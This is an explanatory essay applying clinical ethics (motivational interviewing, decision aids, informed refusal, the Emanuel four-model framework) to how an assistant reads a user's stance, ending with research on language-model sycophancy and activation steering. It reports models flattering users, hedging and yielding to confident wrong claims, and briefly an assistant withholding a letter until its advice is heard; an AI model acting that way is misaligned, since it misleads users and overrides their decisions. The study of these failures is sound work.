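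In the same trial, clients who resisted more were drinking more up to two years later. That finding is only a correlation, and people who don't intend to give up drinking will probably argue more and drink more whatever the counsellor does.

Later research is mixed. *Mechanisms of Motivational Interviewing for Antiretroviral Medication Adherence in People with HIV* summarises a meta-analysis in which advising, confronting and directing clients, which motivational interviewing discourages, were associated with more talk against change. The recommended techniques were too, perhaps because exploring ambivalence brings out arguments on both sides. *The Language of Change* found that talk against change was no more likely than usual after a therapist used the discouraged techniques. Arguing with people doesn't always make them defend their position, but it seems to do so often enough to be a poor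 way to start.

In *The Mind and Heart When Helping*, from a later edition of their book, Miller and Rollnick (2023) add that people who are told they can't do something want to reassert their freedom, and that acknowledging this freedom often makes them less defensive. An assistant can do the same when it has a relevant fact to share, for example by saying "This is your decision, and the letter is below. If you leave before the 28th, you may lose the bonus you mentioned." This gives the user the same information as a warning, with less to argue against.

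### Techniques that clinicians use

Clinicians have several ways of finding out what someone thinks without arguing. Each reduces some kinds of influence, and none is completely neutral.

Ask-tell-ask puts a piece of information between two questions. *From Persuasion to Partnership*, a review for vets, describes a version in which the vet asks what the client already knows and then asks permission before adding to it. A vet might ask the owner of an overweight dog what they have heard about feeding it. If the owner says they follow the amounts on the packet, the vet asks if she can add something, explains that those amounts are meant for a more active dog, and then asks, "How does that fit with what you do at home?" The first question helps the vet avoid explaining what the owner already knows, and the last one shows her what the owner made of the new information.

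Informing before eliciting means explaining the options before asking which one the person wants. A doctor who begins with "Do you want the operation?" will get an answer based on whatever the patient already believes. The doctor might instead say, "Most slipped discs get better without surgery, though it can take months. An operation may help sooner, but it has risks. What matters most to you?" The patient might reply, "I can't be off work all spring." The doctor can still slant this explanation. In the shinbone experiment, people gave more weight to avoiding losses than to possible gains, so "one in ten has a complication" and "nine in ten have none" may lead to different choices.

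Open questions let the person decide what the answer is about. If a doctor asks a smoker, "Do you want to quit?", he has to choose between yes and no. If she asks, "How do you feel about smoking these days?", he might say, "It gets me through the day, but my daughter hates it," which shows that he is ambivalent and why. An open question can still steer the person toward one side. Miller and Rollnick suggest "What are the three best reasons for you to do it?", which lets the person choose the reasons but asks only for reasons to change. They end with "So what do you think you'll do?", which also lets the person decide whether to change.

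A reflective statement offers the listener's understanding for the person to confirm or correct. *A Motivational Interviewing Chatbot With Generative Reflections* distinguishes simple reflections, which repeat or rephrase what the person said, from complex ones, which add a guess. Suppose a patient says, "Everyone keeps telling me to have this operation," and the nurse answers, "And you're not sure you want it." The patient replies, "No, I do want it. I just wish they'd let me decide for myself." The nurse guessed wrong but learned something she might not have thought to ask about. But a listener can also steer the conversation by choosing what to reflect. If a user says, "I'd miss the team, but I can't stand my manager," and the assistant mentions only the manager, the user will probably keep talking about him.

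### Making people choose between good things

In some exercises, people say what they would give up. *Clarifying Values* calls these values clarification methods and lists many kinds. In one, people say how many years of life they would trade for better health. In another, they divide a fixed number of points among the things that matter to them.

A fixed budget solves a problem with ordinary ratings. *Features of Computer-Based Decision Aids* reports that when patients rate each outcome from 1 to 10, they may rate everything as equally important. This happened in the survey where long life and little suffering both had a median rating of 10. Ranking the outcomes avoids the problem because only one can come first.

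An assistant could ask a user who is unsure about resigning to divide ten points between peace of mind, income and colleagues. Suppose the user replies "five, three and two", then scores two plans from 0 to 10 on each:

| | Peace of mind (5) | Income (3) | Colleagues (2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave now | 9 | 2 | 3 | 57 |
| Leave after the bonus | 6 | 7 | 5 | 61 |

Each total is the sum of the scores, each multiplied by its points. For leaving now, it is (5 × 9) + (3 × 2) + (2 × 3) = 57. Waiting scores slightly higher. But if the user moves one point from income to peace of mind, leaving now leads by 64 to 60. The calculation is useful because it shows the user what the decision depends on, and a user who is disappointed by the result has also learned something. The assistant should not treat the higher total as the user's decision.

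The assistant also influences the result by choosing the list. If it had split peace of mind into "sleep" and "mood", the user might have given them more than five points in total.

### Do these methods work?

A decision aid is a leaflet, video or program that sets out the options and helps a patient weigh them, usually by informing first and asking about values afterwards. The largest body of evidence is the Cochrane review *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), which covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants and 71 different decisions. Compared with usual care:

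- Patients scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on tests of knowledge.
- They were 1.94 times as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks.
- They were 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that matched their values.
- They were no more or less likely to regret the decision.

Using an aid during a consultation made it about a minute and a half longer.

The evidence on knowledge is strong, with 107 trials behind it. The result on matching values comes from 21 trials, and the reviewers have only moderate confidence in it. It is also a relative figure, so if 30% of patients would otherwise have made an informed choice that matched their values, multiplying by 1.75 gives about 53%. Some of the gain may come from the "informed" part of the measure, since patients who know more are more likely to meet it.

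The reviewers also couldn't tell from the reports of 161 of the 209 trials whether participants and staff knew who had received the aid, and they rated 34 trials as having a high risk of bias in at least one respect. To check whether patients' choices match their values, researchers have to ask about those values. If preferences form partly in response to questions, an aid may shape the stated values as well as the choice, making the two agree more closely.

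The exercises about values seem to add less than the information does. *Clarifying Values* pooled randomised trials of 43 methods and found that they reduced choices that went against patients' values by about 4 percentage points, or one person in 25, and left patients feeling slightly less conflicted. Methods that calculate how well each option fits, as in the resignation example, produced better matches than the others. The results of some of the pooled trials varied a lot, so the effect of any one exercise may be larger or smaller.

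Motivational interviewing has been more popular than its evidence justifies. In *Effectiveness of Motivational Interviewing on adult behaviour change*, Frost, Campbell and colleagues (2018) examined 104 reviews of it and rated the evidence as low or very low quality in 128 of 155 pooled comparisons. Only 11 comparisons offered moderate-quality evidence of a benefit, such as less binge drinking or more exercise, and those benefits were small and mostly lasted less than six months.

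Miller and Rose give a more favourable example, a trial with 1,726 problem drinkers in which four sessions of a treatment based on motivational interviewing worked about as well as twelve sessions of either of two other treatments. They also report that some trials found no effect, and that the method worked at some sites in a trial but not at others. It is also uncertain why the method works. The meta-analysis described in *Mechanisms of Motivational Interviewing* found no support for the idea that the counsellor's empathy and manner produce the change.

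These trials test whether people drink less or exercise more, which isn't what an assistant needs to know. Motivational interviewing is also meant to lead people to a preferred answer. *Motivational Interviewing* (2023), a *New England Journal of Medicine* handout for clinicians, tells them to "selectively strengthen the side that wants to change". Few people would object to that when the change is giving up cigarettes. But if a user were deciding whether to leave their job, an assistant that used the method as designed would be pushing them while appearing only to listen.

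*Motivational Interviewing: Moving from Why to How with Autonomy Support* (2012) warns that the method may be counterproductive with people who are already highly motivated. An assistant can borrow its reflective statements and open questions, as long as it asks about staying as readily as about leaving. If the user's stance is already settled, the assistant should not explore the choice at all.

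### Ask, assume aloud, or answer both

An assistant that receives "I've decided to resign. Write the letter to my manager" could handle its doubt in three ways.

The assistant could ask, "Have you decided, or are you still thinking it over?" This question includes both possible answers, so it is better than "Are you sure?", but the user gets no help until they reply. Someone who has just written "I've decided" may also wonder whether the assistant read the message.

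The assistant could state its assumption and go ahead: "I've assumed you've decided, and I've given two weeks' notice. If you're still thinking it over, we can start there." Like a reflective statement, this offers a guess that the user can correct, and a user who has decided doesn't have to reply. OpenAI's rule for the question about colleges in Rochester works this way.

The assistant could also write a reply that works whether or not the user has decided. If asked for a resignation letter, it could write the letter and add, "Before you send this, check your notice period and the date your bonus is due." This gives a settled user a useful checklist and an undecided user a reason to pause, without either having to explain themselves. However, it makes the reply longer and only works when one reply can help both users.

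A stated assumption has a weakness that a direct question doesn't. Because silence counts as agreement, it is a default, and the experiments with advance directives suggest that undecided people will often go along with it even when the assistant says openly what it has assumed. Suppose that 60% of undecided users admit their doubts when the assistant asks, as in the earlier examples, but only 40% speak up when it merely states an assumption. Suppose also that answering a question is a loss of 0.5 and reading an assumption is a loss of 0.1. A third of the users who write "I've decided" are still undecided, on the earlier made-up figures. Acting too early loses 2 for a draft and 20 for a letter that the assistant sends. The expected losses are:

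| | Say nothing | State the assumption | Ask directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a draft | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Send the letter | 6.7 | 4.1 | 3.2 |

Stating the assumption before writing a draft loses 0.1 + (1/3 × 0.6 × 2) = 0.5. To state the assumption before sending, the assistant would have to say something like "I'll send this at five unless you tell me not to."

On these figures, the stated assumption is best for the draft and the question is best for sending. The two do equally well when acting too early loses 6. The exact number means little, but the reason for the crossover applies generally. An assumption saves every user some effort but misses more of the undecided ones, and the loss from missing them grows with the harm of a mistake. The assistant can reduce that loss by choosing an assumption that does little damage if nobody corrects it, such as "I've saved this as a draft and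 haven't sent it."

An assistant may be able to admit that it is guessing without seeming less competent to users. Cox, Hatfield and colleagues (2025), in *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?*, showed 111 members of the British public two videos of the same consultation. In one, the doctor openly expressed uncertainty about the diagnosis, and 64% of viewers preferred that video. It worried them more, by about 1.1 points on a ten-point scale, but made no clear difference to how much they trusted the doctor or how competent they thought the doctor was. The viewers weren't ill, and an uncertain diagnosis is more alarming than an uncertain leaving date, so the comparison with an assistant is loose.

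Language models can already produce these forms of reply. *A Motivational Interviewing Chatbot With Generative Reflections* (2023) describes a chatbot for smokers that writes reflections on what they say. It is designed to make them readier to quit, so it steers them towards a chosen outcome, as does the counselling it imitates.

Tang and colleagues' planning experiment is a closer test of the stated assumption. People in it often failed to supply the fact that would have corrected a wrong plan. A plan for two vehicles contains many assumptions, and people had to work out for themselves which one was wrong. An assistant can make this easier by naming the assumption it is least sure of. If it says "I've given two weeks' notice," the user can reply "It's four," whereas "Let me know if anything needs changing" leaves the user to find the mistake.

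## What does respect for a person's decision require?

An assistant that asks good questions may learn that the user has thought about resigning for months and will do it on Friday, three weeks before a bonus is due. If the assistant thinks this is a mistake, it must decide how strongly to object and whether to write the resignation letter anyway. Most people would agree that it should respect the user's autonomy, meaning their authority over decisions about their own life. Doctors broadly accept the same principle but disagree about what they owe a patient whose choice they think is wrong.

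### Four kinds of doctor

Much of the disagreement is about what autonomy is. Emanuel and Emanuel (1992), in *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship*, described four versions of the doctor's role, each with its own answer:

| Model | The patient's values | Autonomy | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paternalistic | Objective, and shared with the doctor | Agreeing to what is best, now or later | Infers what is best and presents the facts that favour it |
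| Informative | Fixed, and known to the patient | Control over treatment | Informs, then carries out the patient's choice |
| Interpretive | Unclear or conflicting | Understanding oneself | Informs and asks, then suggests what the patient wants |
| Deliberative | Open to change through discussion | Moral self-development | Informs and asks, then argues for the values that seem best |

Their example is a recently divorced 43-year-old woman who has gone back to work and has breast cancer that has not spread. The paternalistic doctor tells her that radiation is best, has already sent for the specialist, and says that chemotherapy is worth a few months of hardship. The informative doctor gives her the survival and recurrence rates, mentions trials she could join, and recommends nothing. The interpretive doctor talks to her about her life and says that she seems torn between fighting the cancer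 and putting her life back in order. He thinks this points to radiation without chemotherapy, and he asks, "Do I understand you?" The deliberative doctor urges her to join a chemotherapy trial, partly because she would get excellent care and partly because it would help other women, as earlier patients had helped her.

These doctors differ partly in what they assume about her stance. The informative doctor treats her values as settled and thinks she lacks only facts. The interpretive doctor expects her to be ambivalent. The deliberative doctor thinks that even values she is sure of might be worth changing. The paternalistic doctor sees little need to find out what her values are.

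Emanuel and Emanuel prefer the deliberative model. They argue that people can reflect on their desires and revise them, as when a smoker wants a cigarette but wishes he didn't. On their view, someone who picks freely from a list without examining what they want is not fully autonomous. They also point out that we already expect doctors to urge patients to stop smoking, and that we think poorly of a doctor who is technically skilled but detached.

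Emanuel and Emanuel take the objections to the deliberative model seriously. A doctor has no special knowledge of how health ranks against everything else a patient cares about, and the patient's treatment might depend on which doctor they saw. Patients also come for treatment, and few hope to revise their values. Emanuel and Emanuel reply that the deliberative doctor, like a good teacher, persuades and never imposes. The interpretive model carries a different risk, because a busy doctor may present his own values as the patient's, and a frightened patient may accept them.

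That reply is more convincing for a patient's family doctor of twenty years than for an assistant. Emanuel and Emanuel allow the informative model in a walk-in clinic, where the doctor sees the patient once and has no chance to learn what they value. Most conversations with an assistant are like that. Their deliberative doctor also keeps to values that bear on health, whereas users ask assistants about jobs, marriages and religion. And patients who dislike a doctor's values can find another doctor, while a widely used assistant would press the same values on everybody. The informative model is therefore a better starting point for an assistant, and the interpretive model is better for users who are torn. The informative doctor refuses to recommend anything, but an assistant need not, since refusing would be unhelpful to a user who asks what it thinks.

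### Helping without agreeing

Someone can carry out another person's decision without endorsing it, accepting the beliefs behind it, or staying silent about its risks, though these are easy to confuse. A surgeon who agrees to operate on a Jehovah's Witness without giving blood may think the patient's decision is terrible, reject the reading of scripture behind it, and tell him plainly that he could bleed to death. She can do all of this and still withhold blood during the operation, as she promised.

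A clinician can carry out a patient's decision without endorsing it, because her reason for complying is that the decision is his. It would be just as much his if it were foolish. Kotaska (2017), in *Informed consent and refusal in obstetrics*, wants everyone involved in a risky birth to understand that a doctor who stays to help is respecting the woman's right to choose, which is different from supporting her choice.

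An assistant can comply with a user's decision without sharing the user's beliefs. Suppose a user writes, "I'm resigning on Friday. They'll pay my bonus anyway, so write the letter." The letter will be the same whether or not the company pays. But if the assistant replies, "Yes, they'll have to pay you", it makes a factual claim that needs evidence, and the user's right to resign isn't evidence for it. Savulescu and Momeyer (1997) also distinguish choices from beliefs in *Should informed consent be based on rational beliefs?*, arguing that an autonomous choice need not be rational but should rest on rational beliefs.

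An assistant can warn a user about the risks of a decision and still respect it, because the user is free to ignore the warning. If the assistant knows that the bonus depends on staying until the 28th and says nothing, the user may assume there was nothing to mention and decide to leave earlier without realizing that they are giving up the bonus.

In conversation these four things can still be hard to tell apart. An assistant that replies "Great decision! Here's your letter" both carries out the request and endorses it, and a user who was wavering may notice only the endorsement. The assistant can avoid this by leaving out the praise.

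The comparison with the surgeon is limited because she is honouring a refusal. Doctors have a much weaker duty to do what a patient requests. Kotaska says that an obstetrician may not force a caesarean on a woman in labour or abandon her, but should refuse to induce labour if he believes it is unsafe. The GMC, which regulates British doctors, tells them in *Decision making and consent* not to give treatment they don't think will serve the patient's needs.

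A user who asks for a resignation letter is requesting help, so the user's claim on the assistant is weaker than a patient's claim to be left alone. But the doctor declines because she would be doing the harm herself, whereas a letter the assistant drafts doesn't affect the user's job until the user sends it. Declining also protects hardly anyone, since most people can write "I resign" without help.

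### Telling people what a refusal risks

Informed refusal is the counterpart of informed consent. A patient may turn down any treatment, but the doctor has to make sure the patient knows the risks of refusing. The Supreme Court of California's *Truman v. Thomas* (1980) concerned a doctor who did not do this. Dr Thomas had been Mrs Truman's family doctor for six years. According to Quimbee's *Truman v. Thomas*, a case summary for law students, he testified that he regularly told her she needed a smear test for cervical cancer and twice offered to let her pay later. She refused because of the cost and because she didn't feel like having the test. He never told her what could happen without it. By the time a gynaecologist found the cancer, it was inoperable.

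Her children sued, and the jury sided with the doctor. The Supreme Court was sharply divided, as a later California court recalled in *Scalere v. Stenson* (1989), but it held that the doctor had a duty to give her the information she needed for an informed choice.

Dr Thomas pressed his patient repeatedly but failed to inform her. An assistant that keeps asking "Are you sure?" also presses the user without informing them, though with less at stake.

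The information also has to cover both sides. Kotaska gives figures for women who have had one caesarean and want to try an ordinary birth next time. The womb tears in about 1 in 200 of these labours, and about 1 in 10 tears leaves the baby dead or with brain damage from lack of oxygen, so the risk to the baby is:

1/200 × 1/10 = 1/2,000

In the same research, the mother's risk of dying from a planned caesarean was 1 in 2,400. A doctor who mentions only the first figure misleads her, even though the figure is accurate. Some American hospitals have gone further and obtained court orders to force the operation. Kotaska compares these women to space shuttle astronauts, who accepted a risk of death of about 2%, forty times as high, without anyone taking them to court.

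Doctors may recommend the operation, and Kotaska thinks they should say how strongly. But he considers it coercion to exaggerate a risk, call the woman a bad parent, or threaten to stop looking after her. If she still refuses, she is responsible for the added risk, and the doctor records that she was informed, assures her that her care will continue, and does as she asks.

An assistant is unlikely to call anyone a bad parent, but it could more easily drift into a mild version of the last threat by withholding a letter until the user has listened to its advice. OpenAI's approved reply to the employee who was quitting without another job comes close to doing this.

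### When to raise it again

Kotaska advises making one clear recommendation and, if possible, having a second clinician repeat it. Other writers want doctors to persist. *Protect yourself! Make a plan to obtain "informed refusal"*, an article for obstetricians, tells them in its subtitle to always continue the conversation. *Neutrality Is Not an Option*, a commentary on Covid vaccines in pregnancy, argues that a doctor should explore the reasons for a refusal, correct misinformation, and bring up the vaccine again at later visits.

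The vaccine is a good case for persistence. A woman who declines it in March is still at risk in April and can still accept it, so she still has a choice to make at each visit. Her reason may also no longer apply, if she was only waiting for a cousin to have it first. Raising a decision several times in one conversation is harder to defend when nothing has happened in between.

Repetition can also produce agreement without changing anyone's mind. Suppose each time a doctor repeats a recommendation, 5% of the patients still refusing give in because they are tired of the subject. After six repetitions, about 26% of those who first refused (1 − 0.95⁶) will have agreed without learning anything, and the doctor might well conclude that persistence works.

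A new fact is a much better reason to reopen a decision. In Kotaska's example, a woman who has had two caesareans turns down a third and goes into labour. Her obstetrician has advised against this but accepts her decision. Then the labour stalls, which raises the risk of a tear, and he strongly recommends surgery. She agrees, and Kotaska thinks she does so partly because he hadn't tried to frighten her earlier, when the risk was lower. The example isn't evidence that trust works this way, but it does show that speaking up again is justified when the risk is no longer the one the person accepted.

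Sometimes the new fact is about the person's life. Emanuel and Emanuel describe a 65-year-old woman with leukaemia who had clearly decided against more chemotherapy if the disease came back. It comes back a few months before the birth of her first grandchild, and she is no longer sure. She had planned for this medical situation, but what a few more months would be worth to her has changed, and only she can say how much. A doctor who knew about the baby could reasonably ask whether it made a difference, but couldn't assume that it did.

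For the user who is resigning, the assistant should mention the bonus once. It has no reason to mention it again if the user later asks for a shorter letter. If the user says in passing that the new employer has gone quiet, the assistant has reason to speak up, because the user may not have connected this with the letter. A useful test is whether the user could plausibly answer, "I hadn't thought of that."

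### Does arguing with people respect them?

The philosopher Julian Savulescu argued in the 1990s that doctors should do more than supply facts. They should form a view about what is best for the patient and argue for it, without forcing anyone. *Paternalistic persuasion* (Fleisje, 2023) quotes the term "argument-provider" for this role. Savulescu and Momeyer apply this view to Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse transfusions, saying that doctors should help such patients think through their beliefs and not abandon them to irrationality.

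This argument is persuasive when the belief is plainly factual. Someone who resigns because they wrongly think the bonus is safe hasn't chosen to give it up, and correcting them gives them more control over what happens. The argument is less persuasive for religious beliefs. In *Jehovah's Witnesses and autonomy*, Bock (2012) examines Witnesses' scriptural reasons for their refusal and disputes the claim that it is irrational. A surgeon with an hour before the operation is poorly placed to decide whether it is.

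Arguing with someone can also show respect. In *The Ethics of Persuasion*, Galley (2026) holds that, at least on moral matters, offering people reasons is an essential way of recognising them as rational. An assistant that hides its disagreement with a user is managing them, much as people manage a relative they don't want to upset.

Some patients are glad afterwards that somebody pressed them. *Should paramedics ever accept patients' refusal of treatment or further assessment?* discusses a woman whose ability to decide was in doubt and who later thanked the paramedics for putting pressure on her. It suggests that health workers ask themselves whether a patient will look back and be glad. But a patient can be glad of the outcome and still object to how it came about. Dax Cowart, whose doctors treated his severe burns for months against his will, later said that he was happy to be alive but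 that they should have honoured his refusal.

The case for challenging people's decisions less begins with how people respond when someone argues with them. Fleisje drew on about 200 filmed consultations at a Norwegian hospital. In ten of them, a patient was reluctant to follow the doctor's advice. One man needed an operation for a kidney stone and wanted a general anaesthetic because he dreaded the needle for a spinal injection and being awake. The doctor was sympathetic and gave him several reasons to prefer the injection. She said that he could have sedatives, and that a general anaesthetic would stop his breathing, "which is actually scary in itself". He asked about the general anaesthetic again, then hesitantly agreed to the injection.

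Fleisje calls this persuading, because the patient has consented to the treatment but still doesn't want it. She would call it convincing if the patient had come to want it. She considers persuading paternalistic because the doctor substitutes their own judgement for the patient's preference. Her main objection is that someone may end up with a needle in their spine that they never wanted, though she accepts that persuading is sometimes justified.

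Her distinction is hard to apply because it depends on what the patient is thinking. Fleisje gives the example of another patient, who she says was convinced. This patient switched to the cancer drug her doctor recommended after hearing that there were ways to prevent severe numbness, the side effect she feared. But she also said that the doctor had the competence and experience, so perhaps she simply deferred. It is similarly unclear whether patients were convinced or deferred in *Exploring how patients respond to GP recommendations for mental health treatment*. They at first resisted the suggested treatment in three-quarters of cases, yet 76% left with medication or details of how to refer themselves for therapy. An assistant can look for a reason in the user's reply. "I'll wait until the 28th, then, I could use the money" sounds like someone who has changed their mind, unlike "Fine, whatever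 you think."

Unequal power explains some of this. Patients depend on their doctors and often want to please them, so they may hear a mild recommendation as an order. An assistant has less power over a user, who can close the window, though that power grows if the user needs its help to meet a deadline.

In his own summary, the philosopher George Tsai raises a different worry, that offering someone reasons can be insulting and intrusive if it comes from distrust of their ability to see those reasons for themselves. Fleisje doubts that this describes doctors, who rightly believe they know more about medicine than their patients. It better describes an assistant giving career advice. The user knows their manager and how much they have saved, and has probably worried about their pension, so an assistant that lists the drawbacks of unemployment is telling them what they already know.

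Madder's *Existential autonomy* replies to Savulescu from an anaesthetist's standpoint. Madder argues that doctors should say which course is medically best and otherwise help patients make their own choices. Neither writer would have doctors overrule patients, but they disagree about whether a doctor should go beyond medicine and say what would be best for the patient's life as a whole. Savulescu's position suits a helper who knows that life well. An assistant usually doesn't, so although it should be ready to dispute facts uninvited, it should generally wait for an invitation before arguing, for example, that money ought to matter more to the user than peace of mind.

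### Giving people what they ask for

A doctor can also fail a patient by giving in, for example by prescribing a drug against her own judgement because the patient wants it. This is close to sycophancy, which is agreeing with people to please them when the merits don't support it.

Kravitz, Epstein and colleagues (2005), in *Influence of patients' requests for direct-to-consumer advertised antidepressants*, measured how much a request can do. They sent actors on 298 unannounced visits to 152 family doctors and general physicians in California and New York State. Some actors described major depression. Others described adjustment disorder, usually a temporary reaction to a stressful event, for which the case for medication is much weaker. According to HealthDay, about a third said they had seen a television advertisement for Paxil and asked for it by name, a third asked about medication in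 general, and the rest asked for nothing. The doctors prescribed an antidepressant in these shares of visits:

| | No request | General request | Asked for Paxil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 31% | 76% | 53% |
| Adjustment disorder | 10% | 39% | 55% |

Asking for Paxil raised prescribing for adjustment disorder by 45 percentage points. The actors' symptoms came from the same script, so the request must have caused most of that difference. Requests also affected diagnoses. The NIMH, the US government's mental health research institute, reports that doctors recorded adjustment disorder in 50% of visits by those actors when they asked for medication and 18% when they didn't. Perhaps the request made doctors look harder, or perhaps they needed a diagnosis to justify the prescription.

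Doctors would not have done better by ignoring requests. Among the actors portraying major depression, 98% of those who made a general request were offered at least minimally acceptable care, such as a drug or an early follow-up visit, compared with only 56% of those who asked for nothing. A request is evidence about what the patient needs, and for depression that evidence was often correct. But requests influenced doctors nearly as much when the patient had little need of the drug.

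How the doctors handled the request seems to have mattered. In *Exploring and Validating Patient Concerns*, Epstein, Shields and colleagues (2007) used recordings of the same visits to score how far each doctor had explored the patient's worries. Where doctors did little of this, a request multiplied the odds of a prescription by about 44, and the patient's actual condition made no clear difference. Where they did more, a request multiplied the odds by 4.0 and having major depression multiplied them by 4.7. Multiplying the odds by four would raise a 10% chance of a prescription to about 31%, so requests still influenced these doctors, but so did the patient's illness.

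The figure of 44 is very uncertain, with a plausible range from under 2 to over 1,000. The doctors who explored concerns also weren't randomly assigned to do so, and they may have been better doctors in other ways. Still, the finding is what one would expect, because a doctor who asks "What made you think of Paxil?" learns more about the patient than that they want Paxil.

Doctors can also decline a request without flatly refusing it. *Media, messages, and medication* describes several ways to do this, such as suggesting exercise in place of a drug, or giving the patient a prescription for antibiotics with advice not to use it if they improve by Wednesday. In research where actors played depressed patients, the actors rated doctors who used such methods more highly than doctors who simply rejected or ignored the request. An assistant can do something similar to the delayed prescription by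 writing a draft without sending it.

Other patients want a diagnosis more than a drug. Neumann, Steiner-Hofbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing self- and desired psychiatric diagnoses among emerging adults*, surveyed 93 Austrian clinical psychologists, and 70 of them said patients now came hoping for a particular diagnosis more often than before. ADHD and autism were by far the most common. The psychologists thought these patients mainly wanted relief from guilt, a group to belong to, or recognition, and mentioned access to treatment less often. One patient said she understood that she didn't meet the criteria for ADHD and asked for the diagnosis anyway, because she wanted to be "diverse in some way or another".

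These are the psychologists' impressions, and the patients might describe their motives differently. The survey went to about 5,500 people, and those with a difficult case to report were probably more likely to answer. It didn't measure how often psychologists give in, but they described being pressured with bad online reviews, threats not to pay and threats to sue. Some patients went from one psychologist to the next until somebody agreed. One patient later sent a psychologist the report that finally gave her the diagnosis she wanted, and in it she described her childhood quite differently from how she had before.

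Respect for autonomy can't justify agreeing with a factual claim just because someone wants it to be true. A patient has authority over whether to take a drug or start therapy, but whether she meets the criteria for ADHD is a question of fact, and her wishes don't change the answer. Users put assistants in the same position when they ask for a resignation letter and add, "You agree my manager's a narcissist, don't you?" The assistant can write the letter because resigning is the user's decision, but it has heard only one side of the story and has no grounds for the diagnosis.

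One psychologist said that patients usually accepted an unwelcome result if someone explained it with care, but others described many patients who rejected it anyway. Some psychologists needed extra sessions to deal with these disagreements. Clinicians may get little credit for that effort. Patients increasingly rate their appointments, and Ekblad (2023), in *How should a general practitioner say no to a patient?*, expects those ratings to reflect how the conversation felt more than how good the care was.

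## How does reading the user turn into sycophancy?

A user writes, "I'm resigning on Friday. My manager has been undermining me for months, and I was right to walk out of that meeting." An assistant could reasonably infer that the user has decided to leave, feels hurt, and would like to hear that walking out was justified. It can use the decision to choose what help to give and the hurt to choose its tone. But the user's hope for approval is no evidence that walking out was justified, and an assistant that approves because of that hope is being sycophantic, even if it has read the user correctly.

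Better inference about the user doesn't prevent sycophancy and could make it worse, because an assistant has to know what people want to hear before it can tell them. Social sycophancy, which concerns the user's conduct, feelings or framing, can take the form of disagreement. For example, if a user says "I think I did something wrong," the assistant can flatter them by disagreeing and saying they did what was right for them.

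### What models assume about users

In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) prompted language models to state their assumptions about their users. In one version, a model described the three most likely "mental models" of the user and gave each a probability. In another, it scored the user from 0 to 1 on nine dimensions, including whether they wanted emotional support, information, validation or objectivity, and whether they were right. Many of the messages came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask if they were in the wrong. For personal messages like these, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the models' descriptions.

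A model could produce such a description without it having any connection to the reply. To test for a connection, the researchers looked at the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They averaged these over a message to get a vector *h*, then fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts one of the scores:

predicted score = *v* · *h* + *b*

The vector *v* is the direction in which the activations shift as the predicted score rises. While the model was writing a reply, they added a multiple of it:

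steered activations = *h* + α*v*

A positive α strengthens the assumption and a negative α weakens it. Weakening the assumption that the user wanted emotional support or validation made two Llama models from Meta validate users less. Steering sycophancy directly, with a probe trained for that purpose, reduced it about as much but damaged the quality of the replies far more. The assumptions therefore seem to affect what the model writes, although *v* might partly capture something that goes along with them, such as an emotional writing style. Steering had little effect on factual errors, perhaps because it can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

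The researchers strengthened the models' assumption that the user wanted objectivity, expecting less sycophancy, but the models hedged more. The researchers count hedging as a kind of social sycophancy because it lets a model avoid saying anything unwelcome. They suggest that models steered away from objectivity become more opinionated and so more direct. An assistant that takes "be objective" to mean "don't take sides" will fail a user who wanted a verdict.

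The models may have learned their assumptions from conversations between people, who often want comfort from one another. The researchers asked crowdworkers what kind of support suited a message if it was addressed to a person or to an AI system. For messages that indirectly sought reassurance, 94% chose comfort or reassurance when the recipient was a person and 58% when it was an AI. For posts from the forum, the figures were 68% and 54%.

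Part of this gap may come from differences in the questions. Crowdworkers in the human version said what the writer was seeking, while those in the AI version said what they would expect if they were asking. More than half still expected comfort or reassurance from the AI, so a model that assumed users expected it would be right slightly more often than not. Concluding that the user deserved the reassurance would be a more serious mistake.

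### How the wording changes the answer

Models agree more with people who sound sure. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) started with 40 questions on which reasonable people disagree, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each question into a plain statement, a belief ("I believe that…") and a conviction ("I am convinced that…"), with versions for and against the claim and versions about what "the user" thinks. Three models answered the resulting 440 prompts, and two models graded the answers from 0 to 15 for signs of sycophancy such as flattery and excessive agreement.

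The models showed almost no sycophancy in response to questions, more in response to statements, still more to beliefs, and the most to convictions. Sycophancy scores were 24 percentage points lower for questions than for everything else. The median score was only 1 out of 15, though, so a typical reply was mildly sycophantic at worst. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were less sycophantic than the older GPT-4o.

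The researchers then had models turn each statement into a question before answering it. This reduced sycophancy more than instructing the models not to be sycophantic. It worked best when a separate model rewrote the statement, so that the answering model never saw the original. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, sycophancy fell by 1.68 with a separate model, 0.97 with a single model, and 0.62 with the plain instruction.

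This experiment measures agreement with debatable claims, and the remedy could go badly wrong with decisions. If an assistant turned "I've decided to resign, write the letter" into "Should I resign?", it would reopen a question the user said they had settled. Dubois and colleagues warn that automatic rewriting could change what a user meant. An assistant could instead turn only the claims in a message into questions, asking itself "Is the manager undermining this user?" and leaving the request for a letter as it is.

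Users can also sway models on questions with a definite answer. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) put about 42,000 factual questions to 14 open models. When the user suggested a wrong answer with the words "we think", average accuracy fell from about 57% to 28%. The models responded to how confident and companionable the user sounded, but it made little difference whether users said they had already submitted their answer or were still exploring the options.

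### What flattery does to people

The best-known evidence on users comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026), which reports that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The detailed results are differences in percentage points, not relative increases. On requests for advice, human advisers endorsed what the person had done or planned to do 39% of the time, while the models averaged about 87%, which is 48 points higher. A relative increase of 49% would have raised the human rate only to 58%.

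The models also took the writer's side in 51% of forum posts where readers had agreed the writer was in the wrong, and endorsed 47% of a set of problematic actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The headline figure is probably the average of 48, 51 and 47, which is about 49. The Decoder, a technology news site, puts the gaps on advice requests at 38 to 55 percentage points, depending on the model.

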